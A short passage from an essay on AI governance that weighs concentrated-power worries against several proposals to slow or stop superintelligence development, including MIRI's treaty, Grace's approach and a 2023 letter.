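Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power applies most clearly to MIRI's treaty, under which a small council would control chips and research. It applies much less to Grace's approach, in which many people would slow AI in different ways, or to the 2023 letter's calls for audits and liability. The Statement and the employees' request include too little detail about enforcement to judge whether the worry applies to them.

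Someone can also oppose building superintelligence without settling any of this. *AI is not inevitable* asks readers only to believe that building it now is "not the right choice for humanity". Bender and Hanna's readers could agree with that, and so could Yudkowsky's. That belief is probably enough to justify refusing subsidies or voting against a new data centre, but a treaty that governments enforce by bombing data centres needs a much stronger case.
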